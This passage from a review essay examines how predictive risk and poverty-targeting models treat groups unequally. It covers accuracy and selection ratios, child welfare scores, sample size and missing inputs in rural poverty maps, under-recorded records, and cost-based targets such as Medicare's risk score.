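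Reich then gave the model more information about the less-educated group alone, including food security, family structure and use of social programmes. The average squared error of the group's scores fell from 0.098 to 0.092, and recall rose at many cut-offs. In a simulation where the lender adjusted its cut-offs to maximize profit, the extra data raised the group's recall more than lowering its cut-off did, except when the lender was very lenient. Recall for the more-educated group stayed roughly the same. At lenient cut-offs, the extra data spread out the scores and pushed some qualified people below the cut-off, the same reversal as in the capacity table. The lender was simulated and the outcome was self-reported, so the test is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

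### Scarcity and relative inequality

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that a more accurate model can make access more unequal. They assume the same accuracy in both groups and different average risk, and measure the ratio between the groups' chances of selection. If t is the cut-off, ρ is the correlation between score and true risk, and Δ is the gap between the groups' averages, the ratio for high cut-offs grows in proportion to

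exp(t × ρ × Δ).

This follows because the height of the bell curve at a distance x from the centre is proportional to exp(−x²/2), so dividing one group's tail by the other's cancels the t² terms and leaves the product.

Suppose the two groups' averages are 0.5 apart, on either side of zero. With a cut-off of 2 and a correlation of 0.8, an agency selects 3.6% of the higher-risk group and 1.4% of the other, a ratio of 2.6. With a correlation of 0.4, the shares are 2.9% and 1.8%, a ratio of 1.6. Noise acts like an accidental lottery that gives the lower-risk group a better chance of selection, and greater accuracy removes that effect. Moon and colleagues call this the accuracy trap. They suggest that agencies test how the ratio changes as budgets shrink and consider lotteries within broad bands of risk.

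They tested the idea on records of 135,482 American breast cancer patients diagnosed between 2012 and 2021. Their model used facts such as age, tumour size and stage, but not race, to predict death from the disease within five years, and had an AUC of 0.85. They then simulated selecting the highest-risk patients at different capacities.

| Capacity | Black patients selected | White patients selected | Ratio |
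|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 83.1% | 73.9% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 37.3% | 23.3% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 8.8% | 4.5% | 2.0 |
| *Actual deaths within five years* | *10.7%* | *5.5%* | *2.0* |

The ratio grew as capacity tightened, as predicted, and adding noise to the scores shrank it. But Black patients died at twice the rate of White patients (last row), so selecting them twice as often at the tightest capacity is roughly proportional to their risk. A noisier model would have produced a ratio closer to 1 by missing more of the patients who went on to die. The ratio alone cannot show whether a disparity is unjust, so planners should consider it alongside each group's base rate and recall.

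The second test, which was geographic, used a language model to classify 37,201 case notes on 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency by whether each note recorded progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score was the share of its notes without progress, which averaged 0.44 for families served by inner-city teams and 0.39 for those served by outer teams. With capacity for 5% of families, the simulation selected 9.1% of inner-city families and 3.2% of the others. It selected only about 29 families in all, and there was no independent outcome to show which of them needed attention.

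The formula does not imply that a group benefits from inaccurate predictions. When Moon and colleagues lowered accuracy only for the lower-risk group, its scores fell further behind the other group's and the disparity widened. They expect the same in real agencies, where records on marginalized people are often sparser.

### From score to decision

In many agencies a person makes the decision after seeing the score, and may ignore it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Douglas County, Colorado. The county's model used 460 inputs to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years, and displayed the prediction as a score from 1 to 20. The county randomly assigned teams of caseworkers to see the score or not when deciding which reports of maltreatment to investigate.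 The study analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports.

Teams looked at the score after their first discussion. If it matched their view, they accepted it. If it didn't, they usually explained it away, for instance by saying that the model gave too much weight to a family's past or could not take account of the current allegation. They found middle scores of little use; one caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." A score changed the decision in only two cases, a 16 and a 20, and both times the team followed up a report it had planned to close. Scores and decisions were statistically unrelated. The study covers one county soon after the tool's launch, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

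These reactions matter for a poorly predicted group because most of its members get middling scores. Staff who behaved like the Douglas County teams would set those scores aside and rely on their own judgement, so the model would do the group little harm or good.

Scores have more influence when the agency attaches a rule to them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives scores from 1 to 20, since August 2016. When the score is above 17 and there is a child of 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any exception. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared 79,725 reports of neglect from before and after the launch.

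Before the tool was introduced, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. The gap then narrowed by 3.3 points overall, and by 6 points, or 65%, among the highest-risk reports, where the default applies. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half. This last estimate uses abuse reports, which the county must always investigate, as a comparison group, and is significant only at the 10% level.

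Errors became less common for both groups:

| Share of neglect reports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Not investigated, child removed within six months: White | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Not investigated, child removed within six months: Black | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, no allegation substantiated: White | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Investigated, no allegation substantiated: Black | 24.8% | 20.2% |

But the gap in missed cases stayed at 1.5 points. The overall gap in investigations fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned, though the improvement among the highest-risk reports lasted. Removal is an imperfect measure of danger because it is an official's decision. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool and still work with the county.

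*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found a similar pattern in a randomized trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months, in which supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no evidence that access to the score widened racial disparities. In both counties the score mattered most at the top of the scale, where a poorly predicted group has the fewest people. Rural families whose scores cluster in the middle would therefore seldom trigger a default like Allegheny's, however great the danger to their children.

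## Small samples and inputs that miss differences within rural areas

A model can predict badly for rural households because its structure does not suit them, because it was trained on too few of them, or because its inputs contain little information about who is poor within a village. Interviewing more rural households solves only the second problem directly.

### Splitting a group's error

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into these three parts by imagining that an agency fits the same model many times, each time on a fresh survey of the same size. Take rural households that give identical answers to a questionnaire. Suppose they consume $100 a month on average, and that individual households typically fall $30 above or below that. The best possible prediction from their answers is $100. Suppose also that half of the surveys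 lead the model to predict $70 and the other half $90, so that it predicts $80 on average. The expected squared error is

30² + (100 − 80)² + 10² = 900 + 400 + 100 = 1,400.

The 900 comes from differences between households that the questionnaire does not record, which statisticians call noise. The 400 is bias, the error that remains even after averaging over many surveys. It could arise if the model gives owning a bicycle the same weight everywhere, although it is a sign of comfort in villages and means little in cities. The 100 is variance, the small-sample error that depends on which households the interviewers happened to visit.

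Adding more households of the same kind would reduce the 100 but not the 900. Only new inputs can reduce the error from missing information. Correcting misfit requires a different model, such as one with separate weights for rural households. Extra cases help with misfit only indirectly, by making it possible to fit a more flexible model. Fitting a separate model to each group is risky. When Chen and colleagues did so, errors rose in both groups because neither model could learn from the other group's cases.

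The gap in accuracy between two groups depends on their total error, so villages could have less small-sample error than cities and still have worse predictions. Missed cases and false positives can be broken down in a similar way, with extra weights. If the inputs leave out more information about one group than the other, making their errors equal requires either new inputs or predictions that are worse than they could be for at least one group.

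An analyst can estimate small-sample error by refitting the model on random resamples of the survey. Separating misfit from missing information is much harder when there are many inputs, so a practical alternative is to track how the gap in error rates between groups changes as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues did this with 32,561 US census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men, and this gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. Their fitted curves implied that a gap of about 4 percentage points in miss rates and about 8 points in false positive rates would remain with unlimited data.

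Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the inputs may explain managers' pay better for men. If so, finer job categories would improve accuracy for women more than extra records of the same kind would.

A group's size is a poor guide to how well a model predicts for it. In a second test, Chen and colleagues used clinical notes to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up 3% of the data and white patients made up 71%.

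### How error falls as the sample grows

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe the error in a group g with a curve that depends on the group's own sample and on the whole sample:

error ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ,

where n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the number from all groups. The constants σ and τ set how much error each kind of shortage causes, and p and q set how quickly it fades. The floor, δ, is the misfit and missing information that would remain with unlimited data.

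The total sample matters because groups share part of what the model learns. Rolf and colleagues work through a case in which every input has the same weight in both groups and only the groups' average levels differ. The group's error is then the missing information multiplied by

1 + 1/n_g + a term of the order of d/n,

where d is the number of inputs. The Ethiopian cash simulation had 54 inputs and about 3,500 training households, so d/n is about 1.5%. With 100 rural households, 1/n_g is 1%. If villages differ from cities only in being poorer on average, a small rural sample therefore costs very little. It costs much more if the same facts about a household mean different things in the two places.

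The next table uses invented constants for such a case, with σ² set to 3, τ² to 2, and both exponents and the floor to 0.5. Error is the share of the variation in rural need that the model does not explain.

| Survey | Rural cases | All cases | Error from few rural cases | Error from few cases overall | Floor | Total rural error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 2,500 | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.500 | 0.690 |
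| Add 500 urban cases | 400 | 3,000 | 0.150 | 0.037 | 0.500 | 0.687 |
| Add 500 rural cases | 900 | 3,000 | 0.100 | 0.037 | 0.500 | 0.637 |
| Add 2,100 rural cases | 2,500 | 4,600 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.500 | 0.589 |
| Unlimited cases | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Urban interviews barely improve predictions for rural households here. The first 500 rural interviews cut the error by about 0.05, and the next 1,600 cut it by slightly less. One new question that lowered the error floor from 0.5 to 0.4 would do about as much as all 2,100 rural interviews.

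An exponent of 0.5 is also optimistic. Rolf and colleagues fitted the curve to five data sets and got exponents of about 0.5 for photographs of animals and vehicles, but 0.2 for images of skin lesions from patients aged 55 and over. Halving the error due to a group's small sample therefore takes about four times as many cases from that group for the photographs and 32 times as many for the skin images. These estimates are rough because quite different constants fitted the same data almost equally well.

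The curve also does not account for the fact that cases from other groups sometimes reduce accuracy. The skin images came from several medical studies, and one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. When Rolf and colleagues left out that study's images, the AUC on patients from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

Adding more cases from a group does not always improve accuracy for that group either. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave already trained models further training on chest X-rays, skin images or online comments, keeping the size of the extra training set fixed while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the extra training included any of them, while the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the extra training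 included none of them. How scarce a group was in the original data did not predict whether a larger share would help it. Groups benefited more when the original model's internal representations of them were very different from those of everyone else.

Those experiments used images and text, so they provide little evidence of how large the effect is in household surveys. But a planner can run a similar check before paying for interviews, by removing some of the rural cases, retraining the model and seeing whether rural accuracy drops.

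For poverty prediction, the best evidence on sample size comes from mobile phone records. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) matched survey answers to records of calls, texts, top-ups and other phone use in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. Accuracy rose quickly as the number of people surveyed grew to 1,000–2,000, then more slowly up to at least 4,500. Models made of many decision trees predicted better than a simple weighted sum, except with very small samples in some countries. This fits the idea that flexible models reduce misfit but need more data.

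### Why remote places have few training cases

Most training data come from surveys designed for another purpose. Agencies run national surveys to estimate averages at a reasonable cost, so they rarely pick households one by one from the whole country. The Demographic and Health Surveys, a major source for poverty maps, pick small areas at random, each roughly a village or a neighbourhood, and interview a batch of households in each. Such a survey can give a good national average but leave many districts without a single interview, which is a problem for a model that has to score every district.

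Clustering rural interviews in villages also reduces the information they provide, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. Interviews with 400 rural households in 16 villages give about as much information on the rural average as interviews with 118 households from separate places, if the correlation between households in the same village is 0.1.

Travel makes remote areas expensive to survey. Betti, Sanni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping on a Budget* that interviewing in a new region requires longer journeys and training for new interviewers, and that terrain or danger rules out some areas. Togo's agriculture ministry, which wants to train a satellite model on its annual survey, can afford to survey only 2,000 households a year.

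Data collected without a sampling design are usually worse. Crowd-sourced and web-scraped records are convenience samples, which cover places that people can easily reach and become sparser farther from cities. In a simulation that predicted US population density, Betti and colleagues found that training points concentrated near the 20 largest urban areas produced a poor national map.

They also simulated the effect of clustering in India, starting with 2,000 places in 10 of the 28 states. A model trained on these places explained only 13% of the variation in consumption across the country. Spending extra money on more clusters in the same states raised the share explained to 18%. Spending the same amount on clusters chosen at random across the country raised it to 29%, even though the money bought fewer clusters because those in new states cost more. The advantage was much smaller when the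 extra budget was small.

### Satellite maps in ten countries

Better sampling cannot help much if the inputs barely differ between a poor village and a slightly less poor one. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, which covers ten countries, provides the clearest evidence of this problem. It uses surveys from Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines, a Mexican survey of 2.8 million households, estimated consumption for Indian villages and towns, and household incomes in the United States. The researchers averaged these data by place, and the number of places per country ranged from 1,128 in Honduras to 63,356 in India.

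The inputs were 4,000 numbers that summarize the texture and colour of 2019 satellite images of each place. The model was a weighted sum of these numbers with a penalty on large weights. The researchers trained it on a random three-quarters of each country's places, tested it on the rest and repeated this 100 times.

The rank correlation between predicted and true wealth was 0.71–0.83 across whole countries, 0.51–0.74 among urban places and 0.40–0.82 among rural places. The pattern was the same when the researchers simulated an aid programme for the poorest fifth of places. A national programme reached 54–71% of them, a rural-only programme 38–73% and an urban-only programme 46–65%. Choosing places at random would have reached 20%.

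The table's fourth column shows the share of a national programme's aid that would go to rural places if the planner knew their true wealth. The last column shows how the satellite map changed that share, in percentage points.

| Country | Rural share of places | Ranking better in | Rural share of aid, true wealth | Change with satellite map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 30% | Urban areas | 88.9% | −4.2 |
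| Peru | 39% | Urban areas | 97.4% | −4.9 |
| United States | 42% | Urban areas | 50.0% | +2.1 |
| Mexico | 56% | Rural areas | 90.2% | −1.7 |
| Honduras | 56% | Rural areas | 99.7% | −3.5 |
| Indonesia | 58% | Rural areas | 97.8% | −1.3 |
| Nigeria | 59% | Rural areas | 93.1% | −2.4 |
| Kenya | 61% | Rural areas | 90.9% | −3.3 |
| Philippines | 64% | Rural areas | 90.3% | +3.3 |
| India | 94% | Rural areas | 100.0% | −0.7 |

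Ranking was worse in rural areas only in the three countries where rural places were a minority of the data. A shortage of rural cases cannot be the whole reason, because Colombia's training data contained about 1,100 rural places and Nigeria's only about 600. Another possible reason is that the model has one set of weights per country, which will tend to suit the larger group. Ten countries are too few to settle this, especially since the three differ from the others in many ways.

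With the map, the rural share of aid was 1–5 percentage points too low in eight countries and 2–3 points too high in the Philippines and the United States. These errors look small partly because nearly all the aid should go to rural places. In Peru, the urban share should have been 2.6% but was 7.6%, almost three times as much. A nearly correct rural share also does not mean that the aid reached the right villages. India's rural share was almost exactly right, but even the best of the national programmes missed 29% of the places it should have chosen.

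The researchers suggest two causes of the errors. First, scores shrink towards a national average, which moves aid from poor villages to cities. Second, the images mainly show how built-up a place is, so the model rates cities as rich and misses their poor neighbourhoods, which moves aid to rural areas. The first cause seems to dominate in the eight countries where rural places lost aid, and the second in the Philippines and the United States.

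The images reveal a lot about urban development. In Honduras, a model trained only to recognize urban places ranked wealth with a correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the model trained on wealth itself. To test whether random error could explain the results, the researchers added noise to the true wealth figures until the errors were as large as the map's. In the Philippines and the United States, the noise moved aid towards cities, while the map moved it towards rural areas, so the extra rural aid there must come from something specific to the images.

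Other evidence for the two drivers is weaker. If they explained the errors, rural areas should have lost more aid in test runs with stronger shrinkage and gained more in runs where predicted wealth followed predicted urban status more closely. Most of these correlations were close to zero, though in the United States the one between how closely wealth followed urban status and extra rural aid was 0.47. Even there, predicted urban status alone had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with wealth, compared with 0.71 for the full model, so the American map must reflect much more than the difference between town and country.

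In Nigeria, the map ranked rural places as poorer, on average, than they were. This should have brought them more aid, but their share fell by 2.4 points. Average errors can mislead because they cover places at every level of wealth, while only errors near the cut-off change who gets aid. In tests, recalibrating the maps corrected some of the shifts, but only when planners already knew which places were urban.

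### A poverty measure that finds no urban poor

In September 2026, Algama and colleagues reported that in Sri Lanka, too, models ranked rural divisions more accurately than urban ones, with rank correlations of 0.756 and 0.516. The inputs included phone records, satellite indicators such as night-time lights, and features that a neural network extracted from satellite images. The models learned to recognize divisions that scored below −3 on an index of housing, utilities, sanitation and possessions in the 2012 census. All 1,925 of these divisions were rural.

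The training data therefore contained no urban division labelled "poor". The model's score for a city neighbourhood measures how much the place resembles a poor village, which may have little to do with hardship in a city. Algama and colleagues warn that the lack of urban cases results from the index and does not mean that there are no urban poor. A flat with electricity and piped water scores well on such an index even if its residents can barely afford food. When Algama and colleagues compared the index with official estimates of consumption poverty for 331 larger areas, it identified only 17 of the 25 poorest. Urban divisions may also have index values similar to one another, which by itself lowers a rank correlation, so the gap between 0.756 and 0.516 does not show that the inputs are better in the countryside.

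The study also gives some evidence that combining different data sources helps more than reworking existing inputs. The model found 69% of the 25 poorest areas, as measured by the index, with satellite indicators alone, 67% with phone records alone, and 86% with both plus the image features. Adding a measure of how each division's satellite values differed from its neighbours', to help the model spot poor pockets in richer areas, raised recall by less than 0.2 points.

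Phone records can also miss differences within rural areas. The Sri Lankan researchers assigned the records to areas around cell towers, which are usually farther apart in the countryside, so neighbouring rural divisions often share the same values. The four-country phone study found a similar limit in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, where the correlation between predicted and actual household assets was 0.32–0.37 among rural people, compared with 0.33–0.51 among urban people and 0.44–0.60 nationally.

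Models can also be less accurate in regions missing from their training data. When Algama and colleagues trained the model without one province and then tested it there, it identified 94% of the poorest quarter of divisions in Western Province, the most urbanized, but only 46% in Northern Province, which has a history of armed conflict. They did not test whether more training data would close that gap.

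### People without phones

Phone-based targeting also misses people without phones, who have no records to score, and a bigger sample cannot fix this. The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) warns that such programmes may miss the most marginalized people where phone ownership is limited. Aiken and colleagues tested their four-country models only on phone users. They say that excluding people without phones may do little harm in a programme for phone owners but could do more harm in one for the rural poor.

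The harm from missing phone data depends on what the agency assumes about households without phones. In a study of an Afghan anti-poverty programme, Aiken et al. (2023) found that phone records identified the poorest phone-owning households nearly as accurately as survey data on assets or consumption. When the analysis also covered households without phones, the method stayed accurate if it counted them all as very poor, but did badly if it left them out. Counting them as very poor would work less well where many better-off households have no phone, or where people can hide one.

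A cash programme in Bangladesh used the stricter rule. According to slides by Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, it chose 22,000 households in rural Cox's Bazar from January 2024, aiming for the poorest 21%. The 4% of households without phones were ineligible. If they were no more likely than other households to be among the poorest 21%, the rule excluded 4% of the target group. If all of them were among the poorest 21%, it excluded 19%.

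The same team's full study, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (2025), compared phone-based targeting with other methods in Bangladesh and Togo. Proxy means tests were the most accurate, but phone data were more cost-effective when the budget was small relative to the number of households to screen. Excluding people without phones can also do the most damage in small programmes. The same 4% of households could make up at most 19% of the poorest 21%, but up to 40% of the poorest tenth.

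## Missing records and the wrong prediction target

Households without phones have no phone records to score. Other people appear in an agency's files but still get misleading scores, because their records are less complete than other groups' records or because the model predicts a poor measure of need. A bigger sample fixes neither problem, since the new cases have the same gaps and the same prediction target. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), the gap in recall between groups stayed about the same even when the training data excluded the disadvantaged group entirely.

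### When a zero means "unknown"

Many inputs in government files are counts, such as the number of times a parent has had mental health treatment. A zero can mean that the parent never had treatment or that the agency has no record of it. American public agencies often hold medical claims for people on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes, but not for people with private insurance. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, studied how such gaps affect who gets selected.

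Suppose a county scores 1,000 families on the risk that officials will remove a child from home. Half have public insurance and half have private insurance. In each half, one family in five has had mental health treatment, and the true risk is 30% for those families and 10% for the rest. The county has treatment records only for publicly insured families, so its model can separate 100 families with a record from 900 without one. Those 900 include 100 treated families with private insurance, which raises the group's average risk to (800 × 10% + 100 × 30%)/900 = 12.2%.

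| Family | Number | True risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance, treated | 100 | 30% | 30% |
| Public insurance, untreated | 400 | 10% | 12.2% |
| Private insurance, treated | 100 | 30% | 12.2% |
| Private insurance, untreated | 400 | 10% | 12.2% |

If the county investigates the 100 families with the highest scores, all of them will have public insurance. With complete records, 200 families would tie at 30%, and a lottery would pick about 50 from each insurance group. Treated families with public insurance have correct scores, but their chance of an inquiry is twice what it would be with complete records, because the model misses equally risky families with private insurance. Untreated families with public insurance get inflated scores, because the model can't tell them apart from privately insured families whose treatment is missing from the records. The percentages would be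 the same with a million families.

Akpinar and colleagues proved more general results for models that score people with a weighted sum of inputs. As more of an input goes unrecorded, the model gives it less weight and gives more to other inputs that tend to accompany it. In the example, a recorded treatment adds 17.8 percentage points of risk instead of 20. A programme that selects only the people with the highest scores will then usually include too few from the group with less complete records.

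The exception arises when the missing input normally offsets the others. Visits to paediatricians and visits to doctors for adults both suggest poorer health, but people with many of one have few of the other. If one kind goes unrecorded for a group, nothing offsets the other, so the group's scores can spread out and a larger share can reach a high cut-off. Akpinar and colleagues think this pattern is uncommon in practice.

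Researchers tested the theory by replacing up to 90% of one group's entries in one column with zeros. In census data from California, hiding the education or working hours of either men or women led the model to select too few of that group as high earners. Hiding one group's past convictions in the COMPAS data also led the model to select too few people from that group.

They also imitated a model that Allegheny County built to offer families voluntary support, using a county's records of newborn children to predict removal from home within three years. When they set behavioural health fields to zero for mothers without Medicaid, the model selected Medicaid families about 10% more often if there was capacity for fewer than 10% of families. The full effect of missing records may be larger, because the county's files probably already lacked much of the privately insured mothers' history.

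### Why the usual repairs fail

Standard methods for missing data assume that missing values are marked as missing. When the file records them as zeros instead, each method has a drawback.

An agency can drop the affected input, but this also removes information about real differences between groups. Women in the census data worked 35 hours a week on average and men 40, so a model without working hours selected too many women as high earners. In the county data, dropping the behavioural health fields reversed the disparity between families with and without Medicaid. It also led to more Black families being selected when capacity was below about 7%.

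Another method fills gaps with plausible values. Because nobody knows which zeros are real and which are missing records, it has to replace them all. Many people in the COMPAS data had no past convictions, and assigning them convictions led the model to select too many people from the group with hidden convictions, where it had previously selected too few.

A third method trains the model only on cases with non-zero entries. This recovered the correct weights in the COMPAS test, but the selection gap grew. The model still had to score people from incomplete records, and it no longer compensated by relying more on the other inputs.

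Akpinar and colleagues propose a two-part correction. The first part adjusts the training error for the share of entries that the data records, so that the effect of unrecorded entries cancels out on average. The second part, applied during scoring, replaces each recorded zero with the average true value among people in the same group whose record shows zero.

In the county example, privately insured families have had 0.2 treatments on average, so each of them gets a score of 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 14%. Publicly insured families with no recorded treatments get 10%. The scores are now right on average for both groups, but the top 100 families still all have public insurance, because the repair doesn't show which privately insured families had treatment.

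The repair worked better on the COMPAS data, where other inputs partly made up for the missing one. Selection gaps shrank considerably with no loss of accuracy. The researchers themselves had hidden the convictions, whereas a real agency would have to estimate what share of entries its files record. It could use an outside source, such as private insurers' claims, or its own files if it is willing to assume that entries go missing at random within each group.

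### Predicting cost instead of illness

A model with complete records can still be trained to predict the wrong thing. The best-known case is a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra nursing and appointments. It predicted health costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital.

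Obermeyer and colleagues found that at the 97th percentile of the score, where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on treating the same illnesses, and the score ranked them as healthier than they were. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recounts that the score was well calibrated on cost for both groups, so an audit against recorded costs would have found little wrong.

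The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those enrolled automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the simulation used each patient's known conditions. A model that had to predict illness would make mistakes, so it would probably produce a smaller increase.

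### Medicare's risk score in rural areas

The score that Medicare uses to adjust payments may have both faults. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, uses it to predict a person's medical spending over the next year. Doctors and hospitals record diagnosis codes when they treat someone. One version of the model, V24, sorts these codes into 86 categories of illness, each with its own weight. CMS adds up the weights for a person's categories, age and sex, then scales the total so that the average score is 1. An illness that nobody has diagnosed or coded does not raise the score.

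Parikh, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score*, tested V24 on 4,170,277 people in traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. The researchers counted the 874,847 people who lived in non-metropolitan counties as rural. They used 2018 diagnoses to predict 2019 spending, then compared predicted with actual spending among people with similar scores.

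They also used death as a measure of illness, because it does not depend on how much care people use and Medicare records it for everyone. They fitted new models to predict death in 2019 from the same diagnoses, age and sex, using 60% of the sample, and tested them on the other 40%. Among rural people, 17% more died than the models predicted (an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.17), while among urban people 4% fewer died than predicted (0.96). The gap was larger among people who were also on Medicaid.

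| Group | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, Medicare only | 3.41% | 3.69% | 1.08 |
| Urban, Medicare only | 3.61% | 3.50% | 0.97 |
| Rural, also on Medicaid | 5.53% | 6.73% | 1.22 |
| Urban, also on Medicaid | 5.96% | 5.59% | 0.94 |

The last column is calculated from the death rates. For people on Medicare alone, the paper gives lower ratios, 1.04 and 0.91, which do not match its own rates. Combining the two rural rows by size also gives about 1.12 instead of 1.17. The direction is the same either way.

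Spending errors went in the opposite direction. For rural people on Medicare alone, the score predicted average spending of $8,112, but actual spending averaged $7,924. For rural people also on Medicaid, it predicted $12,810, but actual spending averaged $11,599. Predictions for urban people were accurate. A stricter definition of "rural" gave similar results. Using standard prices reduced the errors, but the score still overpredicted more for rural people.

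Parikh and colleagues mainly blame the use of spending as the prediction target. But the models that produced the 1.17 figure predicted deaths, so a spending target cannot explain it. The diagnosis codes understate rural people's risk of dying, possibly because fewer rural illnesses are recorded or because the same illness is more dangerous far from a hospital. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. The cost results are further evidence that spending is a poor target, because rural people cost less than their recorded illnesses predicted even though more of them died.

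The data cover only 2018 and 2019 and leave out private plans and people with kidney failure. The researchers could not see the adjustments that CMS later makes to scores, or diagnoses from health risk assessments. They expect those assessments would widen the gap, because rural people get fewer home visits for them. The estimates for rural people on Medicaid are less precise than the others. Death is an incomplete measure of need, since conditions such as arthritis can be disabling and expensive without being fatal.

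### How the score affects payments

Under Medicare Advantage, private plans provide coverage, and Medicare pays them a base rate for the county multiplied by the member's risk score. If the base rate were $1,000 a month, an unrecorded illness that would have added 0.3 to the score would cost a plan $3,600 a year. The base rate reflects past spending in the county, so it is lower where people have used little care. The score also influences spending targets and quality ratings for groups of doctors and hospitals. A rural provider whose records understate how sick its patients are can get a tighter target and a worse rating.

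Payments for rural members are slightly higher than the cost of their care, but too low for how ill these members are. Parikh and colleagues suggest that this could make rural members profitable for plans that restrict their care further, or give plans more money to treat them.

Private plans have a reason to record as many diagnoses as possible. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2025) that the same person gets a higher score in a private plan than in traditional Medicare, partly because private plans document diagnoses more thoroughly. To compensate, CMS will reduce every private plan's scores by 5.9% in 2027, even if the plan records its rural members' illnesses poorly.

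Thin records lower the risk scores of both rural Medicare patients and privately insured families in child protection. This hurts the patients, because a high score brings money, but helps the families, because a high score brings an inquiry. Rural people can have thinner or fuller records than urban people, depending on the data used. Distance from clinics may thin their medical records, but 17% of the rural people in the Medicare study were on Medicaid, compared with 14% of the urban people, so an agency that relies on Medicaid claims would see more of their history.

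### What Medicare has changed

CMS has replaced V24 but kept its basic design. CMS (2024) describes a three-year switch to a model with reorganized illness categories, which became fully effective in 2026. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that the new model's weights come from 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending. Parikh and colleagues studied the same years, but their results may not carry over to the new categories.

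In January 2026, CMS proposed refitting the model to diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024. It dropped the plan for 2027 to give private insurers more time to adjust, according to its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026). *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, identifies this decision as the main reason the final payment rates were higher than CMS had first proposed.

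Some commenters warned that the refitted model would underpredict risk for rural people. CMS replied that a larger effect on some plans does not mean that Medicare underpays them relative to actual costs. It considers a model accurate if predicted spending is between 0.90 and 1.10 times actual spending. Of V24's two rural ratios, 1.02 is within that range and 1.10 is at its upper limit. The test does not account for deaths. From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses from audio-only appointments, which could leave fewer diagnoses on record for patients who live far from a clinic.

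### Changing the target

The right target depends on the decision. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) argues that projected spending can reasonably inform insurance prices but may be the wrong way to find people who would benefit from extra care. A hospital choosing patients for extra nursing can switch to a measure of illness. Medicare has less freedom, because the law requires "actuarial equivalence" in payments to private plans, and CMS treats accurate cost prediction as meeting that requirement. Basing payments on illness instead might require new legislation. It would also give plans money for care that rural members may never receive, unless Medicare required the plans to provide it.

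Changing the prediction target also requires new labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* separates targets that nobody can observe, such as true offending, from those that an agency could measure at a cost, such as detailed health needs. Arrests are a poor stand-in for offending, partly because they depend on where the police look. For health needs, an agency could assess a random sample of patients, train the model on the results and score everyone else from existing records.

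The new measure must not depend on access to care. A count of diagnosed illnesses reflects need better than cost does, but it omits illnesses that no doctor has seen. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also used laboratory results and vital signs, such as blood sugar and blood pressure. Parikh and colleagues recommend health surveys for estimating undiagnosed illness, and warn that electronic health records probably have the same gaps as insurance claims.

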